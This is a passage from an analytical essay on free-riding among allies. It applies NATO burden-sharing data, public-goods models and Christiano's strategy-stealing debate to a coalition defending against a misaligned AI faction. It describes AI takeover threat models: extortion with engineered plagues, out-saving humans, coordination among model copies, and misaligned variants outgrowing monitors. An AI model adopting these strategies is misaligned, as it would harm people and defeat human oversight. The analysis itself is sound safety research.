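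Villages can also match each other's contributions. If each of the other nine adds a quarter of a unit for every unit one village contributes, that unit brings in 3.25 units in total, and the pass holds 76% of the time. If they match in full, it brings in ten units, and the valley does as well as it would under a council. Full matching is equivalent to Schelling's plan for fixed percentages, but allies can gain something from partial matching without agreeing on everything.

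More simply, each village could promise to do its share if all the others do. A village that keeps this pact nets 82.6 on average. If the pact collapses when anyone defaults, a defaulter nets only 47.5, so no village has a reason to default. But the other nine wouldn't want to let it collapse, because without the defaulter they would still hold the pass 90% of the time and net 81 each. The defaulter would net 90, so every village would like to be the one left out and would have some reason to expect the rest to go ahead.

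Matching has a similar weakness. Once one village has spent its money, the others already have what they wanted from promising to match it, and each unit they owe costs the village that pays it 1 but is worth much less than 1 to that village. They need a way to bind themselves, such as an enforceable contract, or money that a third party holds until the others have paid. Companies in the same country can sign such contracts, although competitors may first need assurance that competition law allows it. Governments would have to rely on treaties and their reputations.

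### From students to firms and states

The obvious objection to the experiments is that students in teams of four, who can see what their teammates contribute, aren't much like firms or states. That difference matters much more for some findings than for others.

The amount of overspending is probably the result that transfers least outside the lab. In Nottingham, 30 points were worth a penny and students earned an average of £7.83 for about 45 minutes. Against a single player, the average teammate spent about 92 points per round, or about three pence, more than self-interest would suggest. The Munich students did respond to a doubled prize, but even the doubled prize was small. A company that spends an extra hundred million dollars on defence against AI has to explain this to shareholders who don't feel the thrill of the contest.

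Four is also a small group by Olson's standards, nowhere near the size at which one person's contribution goes unnoticed. A handful of leading AI labs, or the governments of the few countries where they are based, would also be a small group, unlike the thousands of companies that run AI systems.

In addition, each new teammate in Nottingham brought another 1,000 points to spend and another 1,000 to win. The experiments therefore show what happens when a coalition grows, not when a fixed amount of resources is split among more owners, the case where theory predicts the most damage.

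Some of the findings seem to depend on students seeing each other's contributions over many rounds. Students need to see whom to punish, and top contributors in Nottingham responded to what their most generous teammate had contributed. The advantage of larger groups may not depend on this, since Kugler and colleagues reshuffled their teams every round so nobody could build a reputation, and the larger team still won more often. But that experiment is inconclusive because of its half-point returns.

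Teammates in these experiments also didn't compete with each other for customers, and nobody could use what they saved to overtake a teammate. They knew that they had an opponent, what they could win and how their spending affected the odds. AI labs disagree about whether there is an adversary at all, and a lab that doubts there is one may see another lab's appeal for more effort as an attempt to slow it down.

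The responses to incentives are more likely to carry over. Students contributed more when pay depended on effort, and members with more at stake carried more of the burden. A firm would respond to a fine or a matching offer for the same reasons as a student, and perhaps more predictably, because its accountants can calculate which choice is more profitable. The institutional case is therefore stronger than the psychological one, provided that someone can measure what each member does. In the laboratory, the computer displayed exactly what everyone spent. Outside it, a company can describe ordinary product testing as safety research, and a government can count an old cybersecurity budget as a new contribution, so members have to agree on what counts before they can use fines or matching pledges.

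## The case that an aligned majority of resources is enough

Allies may not need fines, matching pledges or treaties if they start far enough ahead. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that people, helped by AI systems that do what they want, control 99% of the world's resources, and that a misaligned AI faction controls the other 1%. He asks whether people can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

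Jessica Taylor's argument that an aligned majority of resources is enough rests on symmetry. If an opposing faction holds 1% of the resources, the people who hold the other 99% can be divided into 99 groups with 1% each. Each group can do whatever the faction does to gain influence. All 100 players then have equal resources and equally good strategies, so each can expect 1% of the influence, and the 99 groups together can expect 99%. The argument concerns games in which the players' shares always add up to the same total, so no player can shrink the total by destroying something.

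The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the faction could use, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain the group about as much flexible influence. In game theory, "strategy stealing" means using a strategy that the opponent could have used.

Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to do with it. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that only wants paperclips can plan for them from the first day, but if it earns money to build paperclip factories, a group with an aligned AI can earn money the same way and save it.

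Copying works better for a majority than for a minority. One way to gain influence is to work mainly with others who share your values, and people can copy this only if their values are at least as common as those of whoever they copy.

### Growing and defending

The 99 groups have no free-riding problem as long as they only compete to grow. A group that builds a power station or a profitable company keeps what it earns, so it gains nothing by leaving the work to the others. In the valley, a village that planted more grain would have a bigger harvest however much the other nine planted.

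Stopping an attacker, by contrast, is a public good, like holding the pass. Suppose the faction can put its whole 1% into a single attack that would take everything the 99 groups own. Each group chooses how much of its own 1% to spend on defence, their efforts add up, and the raffle rule decides the outcome. The villagers kept the money they didn't spend, even when the raider won. Here the groups lose their savings if the attack succeeds, so each has more reason to spend than a villager did.

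Even so, the 99 groups together spend only about 0.6% of the world's resources on defence, and they survive 38% of the time. If they acted as one, they would spend 9% and survive 90% of the time. If 990 groups shared the same 99% of resources, they would survive only about 8% of the time.

If the faction has to attack each group separately, and a group's defences protect nobody else, the faction spreads its 1% over 99 targets. Each group then spends a little over 9% of what it has and survives 90% of the time.

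| | Groups decide separately | Groups act as one |
|---|---|---|
| One attack threatens every group | 38% | 90% |
| The faction attacks each group separately | 90% | 90% |

An aligned majority doesn't need to cooperate when each group can defend itself, but it does when one attack can ruin them all. The gap in the first row would be smaller if the marginal cost of defence rose with effort, as the earlier formula for dividing a coalition shows. The gap also depends on the faction acting as a single group.

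A group that contributes to the common defence also falls behind its rivals, as a lab would, and the loss compounds. Suppose one group gives a tenth of its resources to the common defence in every round of investment, while the others invest everything. After ten rounds, it has only 35% as much as each of them. A group that copied the faction exactly would contribute nothing, since the faction has no reason to protect the others. Lukas Finnveden similarly warned in a comment on Christiano's post that smaller groups might end up with more than their share of resources by free-riding on public goods such as a low risk of extinction.

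### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he thinks alignment is the most important. If people can build capable AI but can't make it pursue what they want, building a very capable AI is a good strategy for the faction but useless to the people.

Several of the others involve threats or destruction. An AI may not need a living planet as people do, so the faction could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat. Christiano notes that AI may be vulnerable too, because it depends on complicated infrastructure. An agent with 1% of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, a threat the other 99% can't copy. He could imagine this being a serious problem. An agent that doesn't mind risking extinction could also use productive but dangerous technology that others avoid.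 He worries less about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

In these cases people have to stop the strategy instead of copying it, which brings free-riding back.

Other exceptions arise when some values are easier to spread or serve than others. It might be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology than of subtle values, or to build institutions that pursue short-term measures. An AI might also save more than people do. If it spends everything it has on future influence while people spend only a tenth of what they have on it, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano suggests that the majority could recover some of this by taxing savers, but the majority would have to agree on a tax and be able to collect it.

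The exception closest to free-riding is coordination. AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easy to merge their efforts, while people can't form 99 equally efficient coalitions. One of Christiano's remedies is a lottery. If the 99 groups pooled everything they own and drew lots for it, each would have a 1 in 99 chance of owning 99 times as much, so its expected influence wouldn't change. But the winner would have nobody to free-ride on, so it would defend the pool as well as a united coalition would. In the single-attack example, the lottery would raise each group's expected holdings after the attack from 38% to 82% of what it started with.

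Such a lottery suits people who care about their average share of influence over the distant future, but not anyone who needs their share to live on. The losers also have to trust the winner. Christiano thinks such arrangements work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences. He also suggests letting participants vote to overrule some uses of the resources.

Paul Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. He adds that a large coalition wouldn't have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad.

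This last claim assumes that the majority will act. Rohin Shah agreed in a comment that people who had solved alignment and held 99% of the resources would probably keep them, provided they weren't fighting each other. But the 99 groups could get along well and still spend too little on defence. Shah also found it hard to see how people would get into that position, because he mostly worried about futures in which alignment fails and misaligned AIs end up with most of the resources.

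### Could an obedient AI keep up?

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the eleven exceptions, doubted that an AI that defers to its users could match one that doesn't. Users make mistakes and plan less well than a superhuman AI. An AI that respects their short-term wishes may carry out those mistakes, and a misaligned AI could exploit them. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program, where a player may know that the opponent is gaining better positions but can't prevent it without handing every move to an AI that plays to win.

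Christiano answered that by short-term wishes he meant something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", rather than "start a car company". An AI with that instruction can plan any distance ahead. If its user expects the resources that others are gathering to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering those. Dai replied that someone could be persuaded that others are gathering better resources and still not know how to catch up while keeping the user in charge. They didn't reach agreement, partly because they had trouble settling what "short-term" meant.

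Christiano and Dai also disagreed about time horizons. Christiano thought people who care less about the distant future would give misaligned AI at most a one-time advantage. Dai objected that even this could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano accepted a related worry, that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

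A group that merely invests badly mainly reduces its own influence, but a group that lets the faction take its resources, as a careless lab would if it lost its data centres to the faction, strengthens the faction against everyone.

Dai also raised the possibility that a misaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that people and their AI can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI only needs to use an equally good method of finding plans, so it doesn't need to watch the other AI and imitate it.

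That reply works for plans to get rich, but it is weaker against a surprise attack. A group that works out how to make a devastating first strike cannot use it against a faction it hasn't found, and once the faction has struck, it may be too late. Early detection is therefore very valuable, and it is another shared defence.

Dai listed further strategies that people would refuse to copy. For example, the fastest way to gain resources might involve making many simulated minds suffer, or an AI might want everybody dead as an end in itself. Christiano agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage. He was unsure whether an AI could deliberately choose cruel methods so that nobody would copy them.

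### When attack is cheaper than defence

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* asks whether AI that obeys its owners could stop an AI that tries to take over. In its speculative ratings, biology currently favours the attacker strongly and cybersecurity does so moderately, while information, physical defence and competition for economic niches are less clear. The essay concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, so a world with many AIs could face an existential threat even if researchers had solved alignment.

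In the table above, a unit of attack and a unit of defence count equally. If a unit of attack counted for ten units of defence, the 99 groups acting as one would spend 23% of the world's resources and survive 70% of the time. Deciding separately, they would survive 8% of the time. At a hundred to one, even the united coalition would survive only 29% of the time. A majority of resources is therefore enough only if attack isn't too much more effective per unit than defence, however well the majority cooperates.

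The essay also counts the law as a handicap for defensive AI, which has to obey it because its owners are liable for what it does. Hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into working for it. But defenders may have legal money and staff, public credibility and help from the authorities.

If an attacking AI's owner doesn't consent to a defence against it, perhaps only an AI that works for the police could legally stop it. Private groups could then harden their own systems but not go after the attacker. This would push the shared part of the defence towards the state, which can tax its firms to pay for it, though countries could still free-ride on each other.

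Economic competition is a more hopeful case. The essay suggests that defensive AI could occupy economic niches, such as profitable kinds of online work, before hostile AI can use them to acquire resources. A company that does this earns money for itself and also leaves less for the faction, so its ordinary growth contributes to the common defence at no extra cost.

### Values that win because they are fast or ruthless

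The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI can do all the work and that people can align it with their values, then asks whether good values might still lose because of their content.

Carlsmith separates this from arms races and similar contests that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they all want a deal, even if it is hard to keep. His harder case is what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up an entire galaxy would get a civilisation to the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wants paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should burn it. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to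 burn the galaxy.

Small advantages of this kind compound. If a locust faction starts with 1% of all resources and its holdings grow 1% more per round than everyone else's, it holds more than everyone else combined after about 460 rounds. Stopping it early would take few resources, but the groups could free-ride on that effort too.

Carlsmith notes that some agents may also gain an advantage by lying and cheating, by not reflecting on what they are doing, or by saving money because they don't care whether their successors share their values. The usual remedy is to stop such agents from arising or from growing too powerful. A central authority that did this would solve the free-riding problem, but he finds this solution frightening too, because an authority strong enough to police every value system for the long term might become totalitarian, or might end experiment and growth. He tentatively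 thinks the best futures would still require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts.

A commenter on the talk thought Carlsmith was too worried. They put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, so that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. If defence does have the advantage, each civilisation can protect its own galaxies, as in the second row of the table, and needs no common police. Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident defence has the advantage, and that he isn't an expert on the physics.

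### What the recent models assume

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a confrontation between two players, an advanced AI and "the human authorities". If the AI has nothing to lose by confronting people, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because people would do better to strike first. Since the authorities are one player, they can't free-ride on each other. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reverses Christiano's balance of power by assuming an AI stronger than humanity that preys on people. It finds that a patient AI would hold back to protect its future takings.

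*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies how people and AI would divide resources by bargaining, mostly with a single party on each side. But one result bears directly on whether an aligned majority is enough. In the model behind it, the AI population contains many variants, which spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share x of resources to people, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction s of its resources.

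If the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch fewer offenders as misaligned variants spread. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below a tipping point of

1 − x/(s × q),

where q is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. Above the tipping point, they take over.

Suppose s × q is 0.4. If aligned variants leave people a tenth of the resources, the tipping point is a misaligned share of 75%, so an aligned minority of 30% would win. If they leave people three-tenths, the tipping point falls to 25%, and an aligned majority of 70% would lose. The more the aligned side leaves to people, the larger the share it needs to win. In this result, monitors give up nothing by monitoring, so none of them has a reason to leave it to the others.

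Free-riding does appear elsewhere in the paper, among AIs that all care about people to some degree. A gift to people satisfies every AI that cares about them, so each would rather another AI gave. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. This is what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, applied to care for people instead of defence. If AIs that keep more also grow faster, a single AI with resources and too little care is enough to reduce people's share, in finite time, until they are no better off than before AI. Mohseni concludes that one well-aligned AI can't make up for the rest.

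Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares. Market prices restrain the agents, but that shared risk weakens the restraint. With parameter values elicited from frontier AI models, diversion stays fairly low for now, though such estimates are weak evidence. The model has no adversary. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes a theorem on decentralised underinvestment and a two-sided game over defensive budgets, but its subject is the financial system.

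None of these models covers several aligned groups that together hold most of the world's resources and separately choose how much to spend against a misaligned AI that can attack them all. So Christiano's claim that a majority can simply stop a minority still rests on informal argument.

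## What military alliances have done

Military alliances provide the longest record of many defenders facing one main adversary. Economists have studied NATO most, partly because it has published its members' defence spending on a common definition since 1963. Its main adversary was the Soviet Union for its first four decades and has been Russia since 2014. The spending figures are good evidence of how allies divide the cost of defence, but much weaker evidence of whether they spend enough.

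### The test on 1964 data

If defence is a public good and larger countries have more to protect, larger allies should spend a bigger share of their income on it. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this using 1964 data for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of it spent on defence, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.64 on a separate set of figures for 1960. If size and burden were unrelated, a correlation as high as 0.49 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

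The United States spent 9.0% of its income on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. The United States had 60% of the 14 countries' combined income and accounted for 71% of their combined defence spending. The larger members also tended to be richer per head, which might have explained why they spent a larger share of their income on defence, but the relationship between size and share was just as strong when Olson and Zeckhauser held income per head constant.

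Portugal was the main exception. Its economy was the second smallest of the 14, yet it spent 7.7% of its income on defence, a larger share than any other member except the United States, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation for 1964 would be 0.73. But if the United States and Luxembourg are left out instead, the correlation among the other twelve is only 0.19, so the result depends heavily on one very large country and one very small one.

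The shared depots and pipelines provide a sharper test, because members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. In 1960 the United States paid 37% of that cost, although its military budget was 74% of the members' total. Smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income on the shared facilities than larger members did, the reverse of the pattern for armies. The theory predicts this when allies share the cost of each extra unit. However, the facilities were all in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host country's property, so many small members had other reasons to pay.

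### Defence that also serves its owner

Portugal's troops in Angola mainly served Portugal's own interests, and NATO's only secondarily, if at all. Todd Sandler and other economists built this into the theory of alliances with the joint-product model, in which one defence budget buys several benefits at once. Sandler and Murdoch (2000) distinguish three such benefits in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*.

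Deterrence is a pure public good. A nuclear submarine that deters an attack on ten allies can deter an attack on an eleventh without protecting the ten any less. Conventional forces are only partly a public good, since a government decides where to station its troops, and an army that guards a longer border guards each kilometre more thinly. Other spending helps only the country that pays, as with Britain's garrison in the Falkland Islands and the forces that Greece and Turkey built up on Cyprus.

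The ten villages show how private benefits change the result. Suppose each unit of effort that a village spends on the pass also brings it a private return of b, because its men catch thieves in its own fields on the way home. The village now adds effort until

v × Y/(X+Y)² + b = 1,

and the coalition's odds become

X/Y = v/((1 − b) × V).

If b is one half, the villages behave as if their stakes had doubled, and they hold the pass 67% of the time instead of 50%. A council deciding for all ten would hold it 95% of the time, up from 91%. Some free-riding therefore remains, but the gap between separate and joint decisions shrinks from 41 percentage points to 29.

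Private benefits also change who pays. The first few patrols probably catch most of the thieves, so each village wants some patrols however many men its neighbours send. Even the smallest members then spend something. If most of the benefits are private and grow in proportion to a country's size, large and small allies will spend similar shares of their income. The model therefore predicts a strong link between a country's size and the share of income it spends when an alliance relies on a shared deterrent, and a weak one when it relies on forces that mainly protect whoever pays for them.

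### How the link between size and burden changed

Sandler and Murdoch argue that NATO's change of doctrine in 1967 made it riskier for allies to rely on others for their defence. Until then, NATO had threatened to answer any Soviet advance with American nuclear weapons. Under the new doctrine, called flexible response, the response would depend on the kind of attack. Each ally therefore needed usable conventional forces of its own, and an ally without them might invite an attack.

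Sandler and Murdoch review six studies covering various years between 1950 and 1992. All the studies that cover years before 1967 found that larger allies spent significantly larger shares of their income on defence. Those that continue beyond the late 1960s found almost no significant relationship in the later years, apart from one result for 1973, during the Vietnam War. Sandler and Murdoch then repeated the test for every year from 1988 to 1999. The figures in NATO (2025) allow the same calculation for 2014 and 2024.

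| Year | Number of allies | Rank correlation between national income and share spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 14 | 0.64 |
| 1964 | 14 | 0.49 |
| 1988 | 15 | 0.31 |
| 1996 | 15 | 0.05 |
| 1999 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 2014 | 27 | 0.24 |
| 2024 | 31 | 0.10 |

Only the first two are statistically significant. But with 15 countries, a correlation must be above roughly 0.45 to pass the test Olson and Zeckhauser used, so the test could easily miss a moderate tendency for large allies to pay more.

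The timing also fits the joint-product account only loosely. One of the studies in the review, by Bruce Russett, found that the correlation started to fall in 1961, six years before the doctrine changed.

Sandler and Murdoch also compared what allies paid with an estimate of what they gained. They estimated each ally's share of the benefits by averaging its shares of NATO's income, population and exposed borders. In 1990, the Netherlands paid 1.47% of NATO's total spending and had 1.54% of the estimated benefits, while France paid 8.45% and had 6.39%. They found no systematic difference between allies' shares of spending and benefits in any year of the 1990s, and they took this as support for the joint-product model. The support is weak because a test on 15 countries can easily miss a real difference, and because nobody can observe what an ally values, so they gave income, population and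 borders equal weight.

### Threat as a missing cause

Critics object that tests based on size leave out other reasons to spend, above all how threatened a country feels. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged this. A country may value defence more if it borders the enemy, has long frontiers or has a strongly anti-communist public. Their theory concerns how much each ally values defence, and national income is only a convenient stand-in for that.

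Sandler and Murdoch tried to account for geography by controlling for the length of each ally's exposed borders, which barely changed the results. But their measure adds up coastlines and all borders with countries outside NATO, so a kilometre of Portugal's coast counts as much as a kilometre of Norway's border with Russia.

Forecasts made in 2000 predicted that the larger NATO allies would carry a growing share of the burden and that admitting the Baltic states would make the imbalance worse. They assumed that new members would keep spending the same share of income on defence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined in 2004. By 2024 they were among the five allies that spent the largest share of income on defence, and the link between an ally's size and its burden was close to zero.

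The Baltic states plausibly have more at stake, which would reconcile their spending with the theory. But if the only evidence of a country's stake is how much it spends, no pattern of spending could count against the theory. A fair test needs a measure of threat that does not depend on budgets.

### From 2% to 5%

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. In 2014, the European members and Canada together spent 1.4%, and only three allies, including the United States, met the guideline. That year Russia annexed Crimea, and NATO's leaders adopted the 2% guideline themselves at a summit in Wales. In 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they made 2% a minimum. At The Hague in 2025, they committed to 5% by 2035 (NATO, 2026). At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, such as troops and weapons,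 and up to 1.5% can go to related investments, such as protecting infrastructure and networks.

*What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, compares spending before and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. After inflation, the European allies and Canada spent 33% more in 2022 than in 2014, and 54% more in 2025 than in 2022. The 54% partly reflects the addition of Finland's and Sweden's existing budgets when they joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. Without those two countries, the rise is about 47%, or about 14% a year, compared with less than 4% a year before the invasion.

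NATO estimates that Lithuania will spend 5.33% of GDP on core defence in 2026, followed by Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece, according to Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026). The estimates are 3.17% for the United States, 2.69% for Germany, 2.22% for France, and 2.53% for the European allies and Canada together. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that the European allies and Canada will account for 42.7% of NATO's spending, up from 30.3% in 2021.

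The American share of NATO defence spending has fallen since the 1960s, but it is still larger than the American share of NATO's GDP. In 2025 the United States had 52% of the allies' combined GDP and accounted for 60% of their defence spending, according to NATO's annual report, as cited by Airforce Technology (2026). In 1964 the figures were 60% and 71%. Much American defence spending is for Asia and other regions, so the gap between the two shares is not purely a subsidy to Europe in either year.

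### Danger, pressure or a number to hit

Europe's military spending could have risen because Russia became more frightening, because the United States demanded it, or because governments had promised to reach a published spending target. All three pressures grew stronger in the same years. Reports on NATO's budgets mostly describe the rise without separating its causes, but NATO's figures for each country allow some rough comparisons.

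If danger drives spending, countries that border Russia should have responded most. The table shows the average share of GDP spent on defence, with every country weighted equally and Finland and Sweden included throughout.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six allies that border Russia | 1.44% | 1.90% | 3.05% |
| The other 23 European allies and Canada | 1.25% | 1.54% | 1.88% |

After the invasion, average defence spending rose by 1.15 percentage points of GDP among Russia's neighbours and by 0.34 among the others. All of these countries heard the same American complaints, and all except Finland and Sweden had the same 2% guideline over the whole period, so the difference is due to danger rather than to the complaints or the guideline. The main exception is Greece, which is far from Russia and was already spending 3.66% in 2021, probably because of its disputes with Turkey.

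The effect of NATO's 2% guideline is also visible further from the front. In 2024, the seven allies that spent the smallest shares of GDP on defence were Luxembourg, Belgium, Slovenia, Spain, Canada, Italy and Portugal, at between 1.19% and 1.58%. Estimates for 2025 put all seven between 2.00% and 2.02%. These governments were aiming for the guideline, since they would hardly have arrived at the same figure if they had been responding only to danger.

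But the guideline was already 19 years old, and the invasion had happened three years earlier. Since then, Donald Trump had returned to office and was pressing allies to pay more. American pressure probably led allies to act on the guideline, although budgets take time to change and some of these increases may already have been under way.

Earlier pressure had achieved much less. American officials had accused Europe of underpaying for decades, and most allies still cut their military budgets in the 1990s. In 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, military spending by the European allies and Canada grew by 6%, but Canada accounted for a third of the increase, and growth fell to about 4% in each of the next two years.

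Part of the difference may be that allies now take American threats more seriously. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a threat to leave the allies undefended would not be credible. In June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that American payments to NATO would depend on other countries meeting their targets. If European governments are spending more because they expect less American protection, that supports the theory of free-riding, since it means they spent less while they felt sure of protection.

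A target also changes what governments count. NATO's definition of defence spending includes military pensions and part of the cost of police and coastguard units that could fight alongside the army, but excludes civil defence. The category for related investments is much looser. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that 17 allies will reach the guideline of 1.5% of GDP for that category this year, but only five will reach 3.5% on core defence. Spending can also fall short of plans. The first estimates for 2025 had every ally with armed forces reaching 2%, but the revised figures put Albania at 1.48%, Slovenia at 1.57% and the Czech Republic at 1.86%.

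The rise was also slow. Spending by the European allies and Canada grew by about 4% in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 15% in 2024, excluding the budgets that Finland and Sweden added when they joined. The allies took about two years to respond in full to the largest war in Europe since 1945. An alliance against a misaligned AI faction might not have two years after the danger became obvious.

### Allies and enemies in the Congo

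Researchers can't tell from NATO budgets alone how one ally responds to another's military spending, because a common danger makes all of them spend more at once. If Poland and Germany both rearm after an invasion, their budgets rise together even if each spends less than it would have without the other's increase. To separate the two effects, researchers need something that changes one ally's spending without changing the danger to the others.

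*Networks in Conflict*, a 2017 paper by Michael König, Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti, studies the Great War of Africa, also called the Second Congo War, in which dozens of armed groups fought in a complicated network of alliances and rivalries. The researchers counted the violent clashes that each of 80 groups took part in every year from 1998 to 2010, and recorded which groups were allies and which were enemies. They also used rainfall, which affects how much a group fights when it falls on the group's home area. Once they control for rainfall on a group's own land, a dry year in an ally's homeland changes the ally's fighting for reasons unrelated to the group itself.

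The study found that ten extra clashes involving a group's allies reduced the group's own fighting by roughly one clash, while ten extra clashes involving its enemies increased it by slightly less than one. The first result is evidence of mild free-riding in a real war. By comparison, a village that free-rode completely would send ten fewer men if its neighbours sent ten more.

One reason may be that an ally's fighting was a poor substitute for a group's own. These groups wanted territory, minerals and survival for themselves, and an ally's victory elsewhere didn't necessarily bring them any of these. The joint-product model predicts weak free-riding when benefits are mostly private, as they were here. Unlike the ten villages facing one raider, most groups also had several enemies, and two allies might not share all of them. A count of clashes is only a rough measure of effort, since it doesn't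 distinguish a skirmish from a major battle.

The estimates also imply that disarming one group gives its enemies less reason to fight, but its allies have to fight more to make up for the loss.

### Nobody knows how much would have been enough

Everything measured so far concerns how allies share the cost of defence or respond to each other. The theory's more important claim is that allies spend too little in total, and a correlation between size and burden can't test that. The ten villages can split the burden equally and still spend far too little, while the three unequal allies come much closer to the best total even though they leave everything to the largest. The weak correlations since the 1960s therefore don't show that the shortfall caused by free-riding has shrunk.

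Measuring the shortfall requires knowing what another unit of defence is worth to each ally and adding up the amounts. Olson and Zeckhauser did not try to do this. They wrote that members provide less defence than would be best by their own values, but that they were not arguing for larger budgets in every alliance. Governments do not publish those values, and they have a reason to understate them when they negotiate over who pays.

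Lower spending inside an alliance than outside it doesn't by itself prove free-riding, because some of the saving is efficient. Sandler and Murdoch give the example of three square countries in a row, each of which pays 1 to guard each side of its territory. Separately, they spend 12 in total, but as allies they no longer have to guard the borders between them and can protect the whole area for 8. Their spending falls by a third without any free-riding, and they are just as safe as before.

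NATO's own targets are another yardstick, but the governments that set them also have to pay for them, so the targets reflect what those governments could agree on as well as what defence requires. The alliance missed its force goals in the 1960s, and Europe spent well below 2% of GDP on defence in most years after 2006. Members replaced the 2% target with 3.5% after a war changed their minds, though Spain negotiated an exemption, and they will review the path to the new target in 2029.

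The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member, which could mean that the allies spent enough on defense, that they spent far more than they needed to, or that Soviet leaders never intended to attack. Russia later invaded Ukraine, but Ukraine was not a member. If deterrence had failed, the allies would have learned that they had spent too little, but as long as it holds, they can't tell how close it came to failing.

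## Whether a misaligned AI faction would act as one

NATO's main adversary has always been a state whose government sets a single defence budget. A misaligned AI faction would start without a government and would probably consist of many copies of one model, or of several models, working on different tasks at the same time. Most of the earlier calculations nevertheless assume that it would choose its level of effort as a single decision-maker.

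### What division would cost the faction

Suppose the faction consists of m equal parts. Each part has 1/m of the faction's resources and 1/m of its total stake V, and chooses its own effort. V/m then replaces V in the earlier formula for a divided coalition:

(X/Y)^(1+a) = K^a × m × v/V.

If a misaligned AI faction splits into m parts that act separately, its effort relative to the coalition's falls by a factor of m^(1/(1+a)), where marginal cost is proportional to effort raised to the power a. Division reduces the coalition's relative effort at the same rate, by a factor of n^(1/(1+a)) for n members. For ten parts, the factor is 10 if marginal cost is constant (a = 0) and about 3.2 if total cost is quadratic (a = 1).

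The table gives the coalition's chance of winning when its ten members each have 100 at stake and together have ten times the resources of a faction whose total stake is 100.

| The faction | Constant marginal cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as one | 50% | 76% |
| Ten separate parts | 91% | 91% |
| A hundred separate parts | 99% | 97% |

When both sides have ten parts, the penalties cancel, and the coalition wins as often as it would if both sides acted as one. In this example, splitting the faction into ten would help the coalition as much as uniting the coalition's own ten members.

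Parts that care about one another lose less. Let each part count a gain to another part as worth a fraction θ of the same gain to itself. Its stake becomes

(V/m) × (1 + θ × (m − 1)).

With constant marginal cost, a faction of a hundred selfish parts loses 99% of the time. If each part values the others' payoffs half as much as its own (θ = 1/2), the faction loses 66% of the time, so it can be dangerous without perfect loyalty. If θ is 1, it does as well as a united faction.

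All this assumes that the outcome depends on the copies' combined effort. If a single copy could do the damage, for example by releasing an engineered disease, the copies would not need to cooperate. Having more independent copies would then make it more likely that one of them tries.

### Why copies might hold together

Copies of a model run on the same weights, so they start with the same dispositions. Whether this makes them allies depends on what they aim at. If they aim to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, every copy values a paperclip equally, whichever copy made it. θ is then 1, and no copy gains by leaving the work to the others. But if each copy aims to pass its own test, their interests differ even though their aims are worded identically, like those of two chess players who both want to win. Christiano's worry that AIs with simple, explicit goals could merge their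 efforts more easily than people fits the paperclip case much better than the test case.

Copies with separate interests might still cooperate if they can predict each other. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of a language model play a public goods game. Each player gets 10 points per round and chooses how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split equally. A point in the pool returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if a copy is certain that the other three will do whatever it does, it expects to end the round with 16 points if it gives all 10 and with 10 if it gives none. It would therefore give all its points without any promise from the others.

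Copies can also exchange messages in seconds. An AI with access to another system's weights might be able to confirm that the system is the same model, whereas a government that signs a treaty has to guess at the other side's intentions.

### Why they might not

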